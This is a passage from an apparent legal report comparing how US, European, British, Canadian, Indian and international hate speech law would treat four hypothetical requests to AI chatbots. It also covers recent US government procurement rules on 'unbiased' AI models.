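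The leading case on threats is the Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. One message told her that "staying in cyber life" would kill her. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A Colorado jury convicted Counterman after the trial court had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. A "true threat" is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence, as opposed to a joke or an exaggeration, and whether words qualify depends on what they convey to the recipient. The state must also prove that the speaker was reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence, but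 it need not prove that he meant to frighten anyone.

Justice Elena Kagan's opinion requires the state to show that the speaker had some awareness of the danger, because people who could go to prison for misjudging how others would hear them would also hold back lawful speech. Incitement requires more than the recklessness that is enough for threats, because fierce political argument often comes within "a hair's-breadth" of incitement, and fewer legitimate speakers come that close to threatening someone. Popehat's *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception* counts seven justices in favour of requiring a culpable state of mind. Two of the seven, Sonia Sotomayor and Neil Gorsuch, accepted recklessness in this case because Counterman had repeatedly contacted someone who did not want to hear from him.

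Fighting words are a much smaller category. In *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942), the Court upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had called a city marshal a racketeer and a fascist to his face. Later decisions confined the category to direct personal insults likely to provoke the listener to immediate violence, so an online post will almost never qualify. The Court has not upheld a fighting-words conviction since *Chaplinsky*.

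The First Amendment has no general exception for harassment, although several laws use the word. States punish stalking and repeated unwanted calls, and federal civil rights law can make an employer liable for racial abuse severe or pervasive enough to create a hostile workplace. These laws mostly concern conduct aimed at particular people who cannot easily get away from it. Handing out one racist leaflet in a park is not harassment in this sense, but pushing the same leaflet through one family's door every morning might be.

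Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages somebody's reputation. A public figure must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A post claiming that a religion's followers are all thieves doesn't identify any individual, so no follower can normally sue over it. A mosque's treasurer could sue over a post that named him and falsely claimed he stole its funds.

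### How protection grew

The law once allowed states to punish group libel as well. In 1950 Joseph Beauharnais, president of a white supremacist organisation, handed out leaflets in Chicago that accused Black people of rape and robbery and asked the city to keep them out of white neighbourhoods. Illinois fined him $200 for portraying a race as criminal or depraved. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4 in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952). Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a state that could punish libel of a person could also punish libel of a group, particularly if it had Illinois's record of racial violence. In dissent, Justice Hugo Black quoted the old saying "Another such victory and I am undone" as a warning to any minority groups that welcomed the ruling.

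The Court has never formally overruled *Beauharnais*, but in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) it abandoned Frankfurter's assumption that libel lay entirely outside the First Amendment. To stop the Nazi march that Bollinger wrote about, the village of Skokie passed ordinances that demanded costly insurance and banned material promoting racial hatred. A federal appeals court struck them down in *Collin v. Smith* (1978), doubting that *Beauharnais* was still good law. The village relied on the pain the march would cause, not on any fear of violence. The judges agreed that the pain would be real for many residents, and so accepted much of the harm that Waldron describes. They still ruled that a village may not ban speech to prevent it, because a court could not separate that pain from the anger that provocative political speech often causes. They added that residents could avoid the village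 hall for half an hour on a Sunday. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) limited what government may do even with unprotected speech. Teenagers had burned a crude cross in the yard of a Black family. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court had read the ordinance as covering only fighting words. Justice Antonin Scalia held that a city may ban fighting words but may not ban only the bigoted ones, since that would leave opponents of bigotry free to use insults that bigots could not. St. Paul could have prosecuted the teenagers for arson or threats. Justice Byron White agreed that the ordinance was invalid, because it was too broad, but found Scalia's reasoning perverse. He argued that if a city may ban a whole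 category of speech because it is harmful, it should be able to ban the most harmful part.

The Court partly met White's concern in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) by upholding a state's power to ban cross burning with intent to intimidate. It reasoned that the Klan's history made a burning cross an especially powerful threat of violence, and that Virginia's law applied whatever the victim's race or the burner's motive. But the Court rejected the conviction of Barry Black, who had led a rally on private land with the owner's permission, because the jury had been free to infer an intent to intimidate from the burning alone. A plurality of justices pointed out that a cross burned at a rally may instead express the group's shared ideology.

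*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) concerned civil damages. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of a Marine, Matthew Snyder, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded his father $10.9 million, which the trial judge cut to $5 million. The Supreme Court ruled, eight to one, that the First Amendment barred the entire award. The picketers had stood on public land, where police had told them to stand, and their signs mostly addressed public issues, including homosexuality in the military. The Court reasoned that if a jury could punish such speech for being "outrageous", it could punish speakers merely because it disliked their views.

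Simon Tam, the Asian American leader of a rock band, named the band The Slants to reclaim a slur. The trademark office refused to register the name under a law against disparaging marks. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), all eight participating justices ruled for Tam, holding that a law against giving offence discriminates by viewpoint. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that officials could turn such a law against minority and dissenting views, which is close to what happened to Tam. Kennedy's argument is essentially Strossen's. Since *R.A.V.*, the Court's decisions have rested more on this distrust of officials who choose between viewpoints than on any belief that hateful speech is valuable.

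### The four requests, written by a person

An American who wrote any of the four texts without a chatbot and published it in the ordinary way would not have committed a crime.

The Holocaust-denial essay in Request A is false, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), where the defendant had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, the Court refused to treat falsity alone as a reason to withdraw protection. The essay also doesn't urge a crime or threaten anyone. Deniers in the United States get into legal trouble when they deal with particular people. A denial group in California offered $50,000 for proof that the Nazis gassed Jews at Auschwitz, and Mel Mermelstein, who had survived the camp, sued when it did not pay him. The group settled in 1985 for $90,000 and an apology.

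Request B, the demand to expel a religious minority, is close to what Brandenburg said on film. If the author wants the government to expel the minority by changing the law, the post does not even advocate lawbreaking. *Beauharnais* is the precedent most favourable to a prosecutor, but a court today would be very unlikely to follow it. The same words could lose protection if the author shouted them to an angry crowd outside a mosque, hoping to start an attack, or sent them to one family with a photograph of its front door.

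The debate summary in Request C is clearly outside every category. The racist dialogue in Request D, including the slurs, is also lawful, because a novelist who writes a threat for a character is not threatening the reader. The novelist's main risk is defamation, if readers would recognise the character as a real person and believe false factual claims about them.

For most of the categories, a court has to know who received the words, when, and what the author understood or intended. A request to a model includes none of this unless the user reveals it, for example by asking for a message that will scare a named neighbour out of her house. A provider that screens requests only for what American law prohibits will therefore catch few hateful ones, and it needs its own reasons to refuse any of the four.

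### Why a company may refuse lawful speech

A provider is free to act on such reasons because the First Amendment restrains only governments, a rule called the state action doctrine. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a private company counts as a state actor in some situations, including when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, when the government compels its action, or when the two act jointly. Running a forum for other people's speech does not meet the first condition. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to YouTube in 2020, when it rejected a suit by the conservative media organisation PragerU over restrictions on its videos.

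A private lawsuit can involve state action, because a court enforces the judgment. FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free expression, traces this rule to *Sullivan*, in which an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement. FIRE warns that damages claims may restrict chatbots more than any statute, since a developer cannot read every answer in advance and might block whole subjects to avoid being sued.

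States have also tried to force companies to carry more speech. In 2021 Texas barred large social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a related law. The Supreme Court considered both in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinion. The Court did not decide whether either law was valid. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

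*Moody* is strong but incomplete support for a chatbot's refusals. It concerned feeds of other people's posts, whereas a chatbot composes its own replies. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, separately questioned whether a platform would be making an expressive choice if it told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relied on the tool to determine what that meant. FIRE argued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that developers express themselves through their choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and filters, although it remains disputed whether a model's output counts as speech. On this reasoning, a provider has a better claim if its staff wrote a specific rule, such as one against Holocaust denial, than if it told the model to avoid anything offensive.

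*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) may be the closer precedent, because it involved a request to create something new. The Court held that Colorado could not force a website designer to create wedding sites whose message she rejected. The decision protects refusals based on the message, but civil rights laws can still apply to a business that turns customers away because of their race or religion. A provider is therefore on safer ground refusing to produce a text than refusing to serve a kind of user.

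American law therefore permits both a permissive chatbot and a restrictive one. The First Amendment would apply, however, if officials pressured a provider into refusing requests. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously held that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views on the government's behalf.

### The government as a customer

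Since 2025 the federal government has instead used its power as a buyer to press providers to remove what it regards as ideological bias. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developers also must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

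Trump's order does not mention hate speech or require a model to write any. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold on the private market. But one of its examples of bias is a model that made images celebrating the achievements of other races but refused to do so for white people. A policy against demeaning some racial groups but not others would invite the same complaint. The order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a provider that publishes its rules on hateful content has an easier case to make than one that keeps them secret.

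In December 2025 the White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask which outputs the vendor's filters restrict and what changes it has made to comply with another government's regulations. A provider that had adjusted its model to satisfy French or German hate speech law might therefore have to explain those changes to an American agency. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate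 themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, at first went well beyond this. Under the March 2026 draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the company's "discretionary policies". Read literally, this would have let an official with any lawful government purpose demand the essay in Request A, and the provider could not have cited its own policy to decline. The draft did not require the company to retrain the model.

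GSA published a second draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and narrowed the government's licence from "any lawful" purpose to the work described in the contract. But it was stricter on neutrality. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that contractors would have had to "ensure" compliance, whereas the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts.

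The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is much milder. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that contractors now need only make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Both it and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* report that the clause no longer explicitly bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The government may still suspend a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what this phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to exclude vendors whose content they disliked. Officials could plausibly apply it to a lecture on prejudice that a chatbot added, unasked,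 to the student's summary in Request C.

The law firm Wiley points out in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. A provider that refuses hateful requests should agree with the agency on how those refusals will work before signing.

The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memorandum that makes compliance with both principles mandatory, though defence agencies may adapt the contract language to the risks of each purchase. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A company selling the same model to a civilian agency and to the Army could thus face a duty of reasonable effort in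 the civilian contract and a requirement of neutrality in the Army contract.

The Constitution limits such terms. The government may specify what it buys, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) the Supreme Court held that it could not require organisations to adopt its opinion on prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. By the same logic, an agency can insist on a neutral assistant for its own staff but would have trouble dictating what the company's chatbot tells everyone else. A provider can keep the agency's terms out of its public chatbot by configuring a separate version for government use. If it decides that one version for everybody is cheaper, the government's preferences will reach the public even though no law requires it.

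## Checking the request against European and other speech laws

Many democracies outside the United States let the government punish some hateful speech even when nobody is about to act on it, but they agree on little else. An essay denying the Holocaust is a crime in France and Germany, while the United Kingdom has no specific law against it. In England, a demand to expel a religious minority carries more legal risk if it names Jews than if it names Muslims.

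### How the European Court of Human Rights weighs speech

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 countries that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. It reviews what national courts have already decided, and does not write hate speech laws or try anyone under them. When it upholds a conviction, it rules only that the country may punish that speech, and other countries may still allow it.

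Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression and permits only restrictions that meet three conditions. A law must authorise the restriction and be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. The restriction must serve an aim that Article 10 lists, such as preventing crime or protecting the rights of others. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it meets a pressing social need, the penalty is proportionate and the national courts gave good reasons. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments less latitude on this last condition for political speech than for incitement to violence.

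In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 protects even ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", because a democratic society depends on pluralism, tolerance and broadmindedness. Richard Handyside, who had published a frank handbook for schoolchildren, still lost, because the Court let the British authorities judge what was needed to protect children's morals. In *Erbakan v. Turkey* (2006), the Court called tolerance and respect for equal dignity the foundations of a democratic society, and concluded that a state may sometimes punish speech that spreads hatred. The Court has therefore used "tolerance" to mean both restraint toward offensive speech and respect for people's equal standing.

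Hate speech cases under Article 10 depend heavily on context, and no single factor decides them. *Article 10 Hate speech* (2024), a summary by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, lists the main considerations: whether the political or social background was tense, whether the words called for or justified violence, hatred or intolerance, and how likely they were to cause harm, given their manner and reach.

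The journalist Jens Olaf Jersild interviewed members of a racist youth gang for television, and the Danish courts fined him for helping to spread their racist remarks. In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10 because the programme as a whole was meant to expose and explain the gang. The court did not extend that protection to the gang members.

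In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by four votes to three, the conviction of Daniel Féret, leader of Belgium's National Front, over election leaflets that attacked the "Islamification" of the country and demanded that non-European job-seekers go home. A Belgian court had sentenced him to 250 hours of community service and barred him from elected office for ten years. The majority held that incitement to hatred need not call for violence or any other crime, and that insulting, ridiculing or slandering part of the population can be enough. American courts give campaign leaflets their strongest protection, but the *Féret* majority thought that racist slogans do more harm during a campaign, when candidates harden their positions and slogans replace argument.

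*Vejdeland v. Sweden* (2012) also involved leaflets without a call to violence. Four people left about a hundred in and on pupils' lockers at a secondary school. The leaflets called homosexuality a "deviant sexual proclivity" and claimed it had a "morally destructive effect" on society (Strasbourg Observers, 2012). Sweden's Supreme Court convicted all four by a narrow majority. The Strasbourg court upheld the convictions, partly because the pupils were at an impressionable age and had no chance to decline the leaflets. The case for punishment would have been weaker if the same text had appeared on a website for adults.

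A politician can be liable for other people's comments. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sanchez v. France* (2023), Julien Sanchez, a National Front candidate in Nîmes, mocked a rival on his public Facebook page in October 2011. Two supporters added comments, one of which blamed "the muslims" for the local drug trade. One man deleted his comment within a day. Sanchez asked his followers to be careful but left the other man's comments up, and investigators found them in December. The French courts fined him €4,000, reduced to €3,000 on appeal, because the comments were likely to arouse "a strong feeling of rejection or hostility" towards Muslims. Sanchez objected that incitement should require encouragement to do something, but the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, found no violation. *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Sanchez v. France* (Voorhoof,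 2023) notes that the judges accepted such liability can have a chilling effect on users.

### Speech that loses protection altogether

Under Article 17 of the Convention, no one has a right to act with the aim of destroying other people's Convention rights. Its drafters feared, as Loewenstein had in 1937, that totalitarian movements would use democratic freedoms to abolish those freedoms. If the Court applies Article 17 directly, it rejects the complaint without asking whether the punishment was proportionate. It can instead consider the case under Article 10 and cite Article 17 as a reason to give the speech little weight.

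The standard example of direct application of Article 17 is *Garaudy v. France* (2003). The French writer Roger Garaudy published a book that denied the gas chambers and called the extermination of the Jews a "sham". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) explains that the Court found Garaudy aimed to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accused its victims of falsifying history. The Court therefore treated his denial, even though he presented it as scholarship, as one of the most serious forms of racial defamation of Jews.

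Reach can matter much less under Article 17 than under Article 10. Hans-Jürgen Witzsch, a German, wrote a private letter to a historian denying that Hitler and the Nazi party had planned the mass killing of Jews. The Court considered it irrelevant that he had written to only one person. In *Norwood v. the United Kingdom* (2004), a man put a poster in his window showing the burning Twin Towers and the words "Islam out of Britain". He pointed out that he lived in a rural area and that there was no evidence a single Muslim had seen it, but the Court still applied Article 17. Yet in *Soulas v. France* (2008), which concerned a book advocating an ethnic war of reconquest against Muslims in Europe, the Court fully examined the convictions under Article 10 before upholding them. It is hard to see why the poster was more extreme than the book.

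A conviction for denying an atrocity can violate Article 10. Swiss courts convicted Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, for calling the Armenian genocide "an international lie" in speeches in Switzerland. Voorhoof (2016) reports that the Grand Chamber ruled by ten votes to seven in 2015 that the conviction violated Article 10. The majority saw no racist motive in his speeches and no evidence of serious friction between Turks and Armenians in Switzerland. They also doubted that convicting him had made the Armenian minority safer.

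The Court treats Holocaust denial as a special case, presuming that it incites hatred or intolerance. Pech (2014) argues that the Court should never have treated the Holocaust as a clearly established fact whose denial is automatically an abuse of rights. In *Perinçek* the judges relied less on how well established the fact was than on history. They said that in the countries concerned, denial connotes antisemitism and hostility to democracy, however scholarly it looks. This partly answers Pech's objection because it explains why one denial might do more harm than another. But it gives a denier almost no chance to show that a particular statement was harmless.

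### The main offences in Europe

The European Union, a separate body with 27 members, sets a minimum for its own countries. Its Framework Decision of 2008 requires them to make two kinds of intentional conduct criminal:

- Publicly inciting violence or hatred against a group, or one of its members, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin.
- Publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, including Nazi crimes, in a manner likely to incite violence or hatred against such a group.

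The Framework Decision lets governments limit the offences to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order. They may also limit the denial offence to atrocities that a court has established. The Framework Decision does not cover hatred based on sexual orientation, so the Swedish leaflet case depended on Swedish law. Pech doubts that the EU needed a common ban on denial. Even the EU's later law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, leaves the definition of illegal speech largely to other laws, many of them national.

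#### Germany

Section 130 of the German criminal code is the most detailed of the European laws considered here. *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung* (Hoven and Witting) reprints its first two paragraphs as they stood from December 2022. Paragraph 1 makes it a crime to incite hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or a section of the population, to call for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or to attack human dignity by insulting, maliciously disparaging or defaming the group. The conduct must be capable of disturbing the public peace, and the penalty is three months to five years in prison. Paragraph 2 punishes distributing such material, or producing it for distribution, with up to three years in prison, and does not require a threat to the public peace.

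Paragraph 3 of Section 130 punishes anyone who publicly approves, denies or plays down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the peace, with up to five years in prison. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court let the conviction of Ursula Haverbeck, a persistent Holocaust denier, stand, reasoning that denial normally threatens the peace. On the same day it overturned another man's conviction for merely playing down Nazi crimes, because the lower courts had not shown such a threat. Several of the offences in Section 130 do not apply to material that serves art, research, teaching or reporting.

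A demand for expulsion is not automatically criminal in Germany. In 2002 a far-right group in Augsburg put up posters promoting an "action" to repatriate foreigners. The lower courts convicted its members of attacking human dignity, but the Constitutional Court overturned the convictions in 2010. It held that wanting foreigners to leave does not in itself deny their equal worth as human beings, and that the courts had to consider what else the posters conveyed. A demand to expel German citizens because of their religion would be easier to describe as a call for arbitrary measures.

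#### France

France's main hate speech offences are in its press law of 1881. Article 24 prohibits public incitement to discrimination, hatred or violence against people because of their origin, ethnicity, nation, race or religion. The offence, which was the one at issue in *Sanchez*, carries up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. Since 2017 France's highest criminal court has asked whether the words urge people to discriminate, hate or commit violence, even implicitly. This test is stricter than asking whether the words arouse hostility, which is why Houellebecq's lawyers deny even implicit incitement.

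Article 24 bis, which Parliament added through the Gayssot Act of 1990, makes it a crime to contest the existence of the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal was set up to judge. The prosecution does not have to prove that the statement was likely to incite hatred. Since 2017 the article has also covered denying or outrageously minimising certain other atrocities, including genocides on which a French or international court has convicted someone. French law does not punish denial of every atrocity. In 2012 the Constitutional Council struck down a law aimed at denial of the Armenian genocide.

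#### Britain

Britain has no offence of Holocaust denial. In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 makes it a crime to use or publish threatening, abusive or insulting words if the speaker intends to stir up racial hatred or the words are likely to do so in the circumstances. Race includes nationality and ethnic origin, and the courts treat Jews and Sikhs as ethnic groups. For hatred based on religion or sexual orientation, the words must be threatening and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred. The Act expressly protects antipathy, ridicule, insult and abuse directed at religions. These offences carry up to seven years in prison. Under Scotland's own law, in force since April 2024, abusive words can be enough in religious cases if the speaker intends to stir up hatred.

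English law can still be used to prosecute Holocaust deniers. Simon Sheppard and Stephen Whittle published antisemitic and other racist material, including a pamphlet called *Tales of the Holohoax*, on a website hosted in California. In 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld their convictions, since they had written, edited and uploaded much of the material in England. Their crime was publishing racially inflammatory material, and it did not depend on the pamphlet being false. Alison Chabloz, who sang mocking songs about the Holocaust, was convicted in 2018 under a different law against "grossly offensive" online messages, which does not require proof that the messages increased anyone's hatred.

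Calls for deportation also have to be separated from the statements that accompany them. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, Lucy Connolly posted a demand for "mass deportation now" and added that people could set fire to hotels full of asylum seekers for all she cared. She pleaded guilty to stirring up racial hatred and received 31 months in prison. Someone who had posted only the demand for deportation would have had a much stronger defence.

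### Canada's narrow definition of hatred

James Keegstra, a schoolteacher in Alberta, taught his pupils that Jews had "created the Holocaust to gain sympathy" and expected them to repeat his views in exams. Prosecutors charged him with wilfully promoting hatred against an identifiable group, an offence that carries up to two years in prison and does not apply to private conversation. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law by four votes to three in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990). Chief Justice Brian Dickson agreed that the law restricted expression but found this justified by the harm hate propaganda does to its targets and to relations between groups. He kept the offence narrow by defining hatred as an intense and extreme emotion associated with vilification and detestation. Justice Beverley McLachlin dissented, arguing that such a law could still deter legitimate speech and might give racists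 publicity.

The Court applied a similar definition to civil law in *Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013). William Whatcott had distributed flyers attacking gay men, some portraying them as a danger to children. The provincial human rights code banned publications that exposed people to hatred, ridiculed or belittled them, or affronted their dignity. The judges unanimously kept the ban on hatred and struck out the rest. They upheld the finding against two of the four flyers. Canadian law thus permits more insult than the law that the Strasbourg court approved in *Féret*.

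In 2022 Canada added an offence of wilfully promoting antisemitism by condoning, denying or downplaying the Holocaust. Bill C-9, which became the Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* on 18 June 2026, made larger changes. It writes Dickson's definition of hatred into the Criminal Code and specifies that a statement does not promote hatred solely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". It also creates an offence of wilfully promoting hatred by publicly displaying a noose, certain Nazi symbols or a symbol of a listed terrorist group, with exceptions for journalism, education and art. Prosecutors still need the Attorney General's consent to bring most hate speech charges.

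The most disputed change in Canada's Bill C-9 removed a defence for good-faith opinions on a religious subject or based on a religious text. *Fraser defends religious freedom protections under Bill C-9*, a Western Standard report, traces the amendment to a 2023 rally in Montreal where an imam, claiming to recite a prayer, called for the killing of Jews. Justice minister Sean Fraser argued that nobody can commit a hate crime in good faith. He admitted that the bill might have failed without the support of the Bloc Québécois, which wanted the amendment. Opponents sent senators more than 200,000 postcards. Catholic leaders quoted in The Catholic Herald's *Canadian Senate passes bill removing religious defence from hate speech law* feared prosecutions for preaching Christian doctrine.

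The Department of Justice Canada's *Canada's stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026) answers that preaching and reading scripture remain lawful, since a prosecutor must still prove wilful promotion of hatred. This requirement is a substantial safeguard, and the Act restates it for religious, political and scientific statements on matters of public interest. But preachers have lost a specific defence and now have to rely on a court's view of their intent. The Act took effect on 18 July 2026, so the courts have had little time to show how much the change matters.

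### Religion and public order in India

India's constitution guarantees freedom of speech subject to "reasonable restrictions" for purposes that include public order, decency and morality. A new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, replaced the colonial one on 1 July 2024 but kept its main speech offences, each usually punishable by up to three years in prison:

- Section 196 prohibits promoting enmity between groups on grounds such as religion, race, language or caste. It now mentions electronic communication explicitly.
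- Section 197 covers, among other things, claims that members of a religious or other group should lose their rights as citizens.
- Section 299 prohibits insulting a group's religion or religious beliefs with deliberate and malicious intent to outrage its feelings.

The last of these protects beliefs as well as believers. Waldron defends the Danish cartoons by distinguishing between the two. India's Supreme Court has tried to narrow the law's reach. In 1957 it upheld the old version, reasoning that it did not cover careless insults. In 2017 it ended a case against the cricketer M. S. Dhoni over a magazine cover that showed him as the god Vishnu. The cover had appeared four years earlier, so Dhoni was at risk of prosecution for a long time before he won.

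In March 2025 India's Supreme Court threw out a case against Imran Pratapgarhi, an opposition member of parliament who had posted a video accompanied by a poem about facing injustice with love. Gujarat police had treated the poem as promoting enmity. The judges told police to assess words by their effect on reasonable and firm-minded people, and encouraged a preliminary inquiry before opening many speech cases. Karnataka moved towards heavier punishment in December 2025, when its legislature passed a hate speech bill with prison terms of one to seven years and sent it to the governor. The bill's definition of hate speech included sexual orientation and gender as well as religion and caste.

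### The Covenant and the Rabat factors

All five of these countries and the United States have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 protects expression and permits only restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for listed purposes, such as protecting other people's rights or public order. Article 20(2) requires countries to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. It does not cover hateful opinion without such incitement, and it does not require the prohibition to be criminal.

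When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it entered a reservation stating that Article 20 does not authorise or require any restriction on speech that the American constitution protects. The Covenant therefore cannot make Request B illegal in Ohio. Britain also reserved the right not to pass further legislation under Article 20.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the Covenant, has changed its position on laws against Holocaust denial. In 1996 it accepted France's conviction of the denier Robert Faurisson under the Gayssot Act. In 2011 its *General Comment No. 34* concluded that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. It also said that a ban under Article 20 must satisfy the conditions in Article 19. France can still argue that it punishes disguised antisemitism rather than historical error, but Article 24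 bis does not require courts to find antisemitism in each case.

UN-backed experts met in Rabat, Morocco, in 2012 to explain when incitement is serious enough for criminal punishment. Their Rabat Plan of Action is not binding. It directs courts to consider six factors:

- **Context:** the social and political conditions at the time, such as recent violence against the group.
- **Speaker:** the person's position and influence over the audience.
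- **Intent:** whether the person meant to incite, since negligence or recklessness is not enough.
- **Content and form:** what the words urge, how directly, and in what style.
- **Extent:** how public the speech was, how widely it spread and how many people it reached.
- **Likelihood:** how probable it was that the speech would produce harmful action, and how soon.

If a party leader demands the expulsion of a minority on national television a day after an attack on its place of worship, every factor except perhaps intent counts towards punishment. An unknown person who posts the same sentence to twelve followers in a calm month would rarely meet the test. The Rabat Plan also has categories for speech that warrants a civil remedy and for speech that warrants no legal penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance. Norwood's poster would probably fall short of the criminal threshold because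 so few people could see it. The Strasbourg court considers most of the Rabat factors under Article 10, but Article 17 lets it bypass them.

### The complaint of vague and uneven enforcement

*Hate Speech and the European Court of Human Rights* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2021) argues that Strasbourg's rulings are inconsistent and have seriously weakened the right to offend, shock or disturb. *Soulas* and *Norwood* are hard to reconcile, which supports the charge of inconsistency. An article in Schweizer Monat objects to the low threshold in *Vejdeland* and a later Icelandic case, where insults could be criminal without any call for violence. In *Sanchez* the Court said that no law can foresee every case, that complete certainty would make laws too rigid, and that judges exist to resolve the doubts. This is a fair answer for a lawyer who can read the precedents, but it is less helpful to someone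 who must quickly decide whether to publish a post.

Evidence from Germany confirms that enforcement is uneven. Hoven and Witting examined more than 300 incitement files from seven prosecutors' offices, dating from 2016 to 2021, and found that prosecutors had dropped many cases over hateful content, a pattern that critics of hate speech law seldom stress. In one case, somebody had asked who was poisoning "your wells", a centuries-old antisemitic accusation, and prosecutors closed the file because the post did not name Jews. Hoven and Witting also cite a case in which somebody wrote that people on a refugee boat should be shot. Authorities found no crime under section 130 because the refugees were not part of the population in Germany.

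Speakers also could not easily tell when a message counted as public. A member of a 14-person police chat group received a penalty order for sharing inciting content, but prosecutors in Münster dropped a case involving 21 officers. Hoven and Witting conclude that the law should be kept but worded more clearly. They would replace the test of disturbing the public peace, which courts cannot check empirically, with a definition of what counts as public. The files come from selected offices, so they show inconsistency but not how common it is nationally.

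A more serious objection is that governments abuse hate speech laws. Sottiaux, in *Conflicting Conceptions of Hate Speech in the ECtHR's Case Law*, notes ample evidence that illiberal states use them to silence opponents. Azerbaijan imprisoned a writer for three years and an editor for four over an article critical of Islam. Russia convicted the blogger Savva Terentyev for abusive remarks about the police. The Strasbourg court found violations in both cases and held that police officers are not a vulnerable minority in need of special protection. It also requires states to define offences precisely and courts to interpret them strictly, so that officials cannot choose their targets. These rulings show that European human rights law does not endorse every hate speech conviction, but Terentyev waited about ten years for his ruling.

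Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) reach a similar judgment about India, where they see a risk of selective enforcement and of companies removing lawful speech. They rank the EU second of six jurisdictions, behind the United States, for protecting speech in generative AI, but criticise its broad hate speech rules. Supporters of such laws would add that failing to enforce them also harms people. In Sottiaux's summary, they argue that hate speech causes mental and physical harm, silences the people it attacks, and increases the risk of discrimination and violence. Opponents reply that suppression is ineffective at best. The German files cannot settle that argument because they show inconsistent enforcement, so they are poor evidence of what enforcing the laws consistently would achieve.

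### The four requests in five countries

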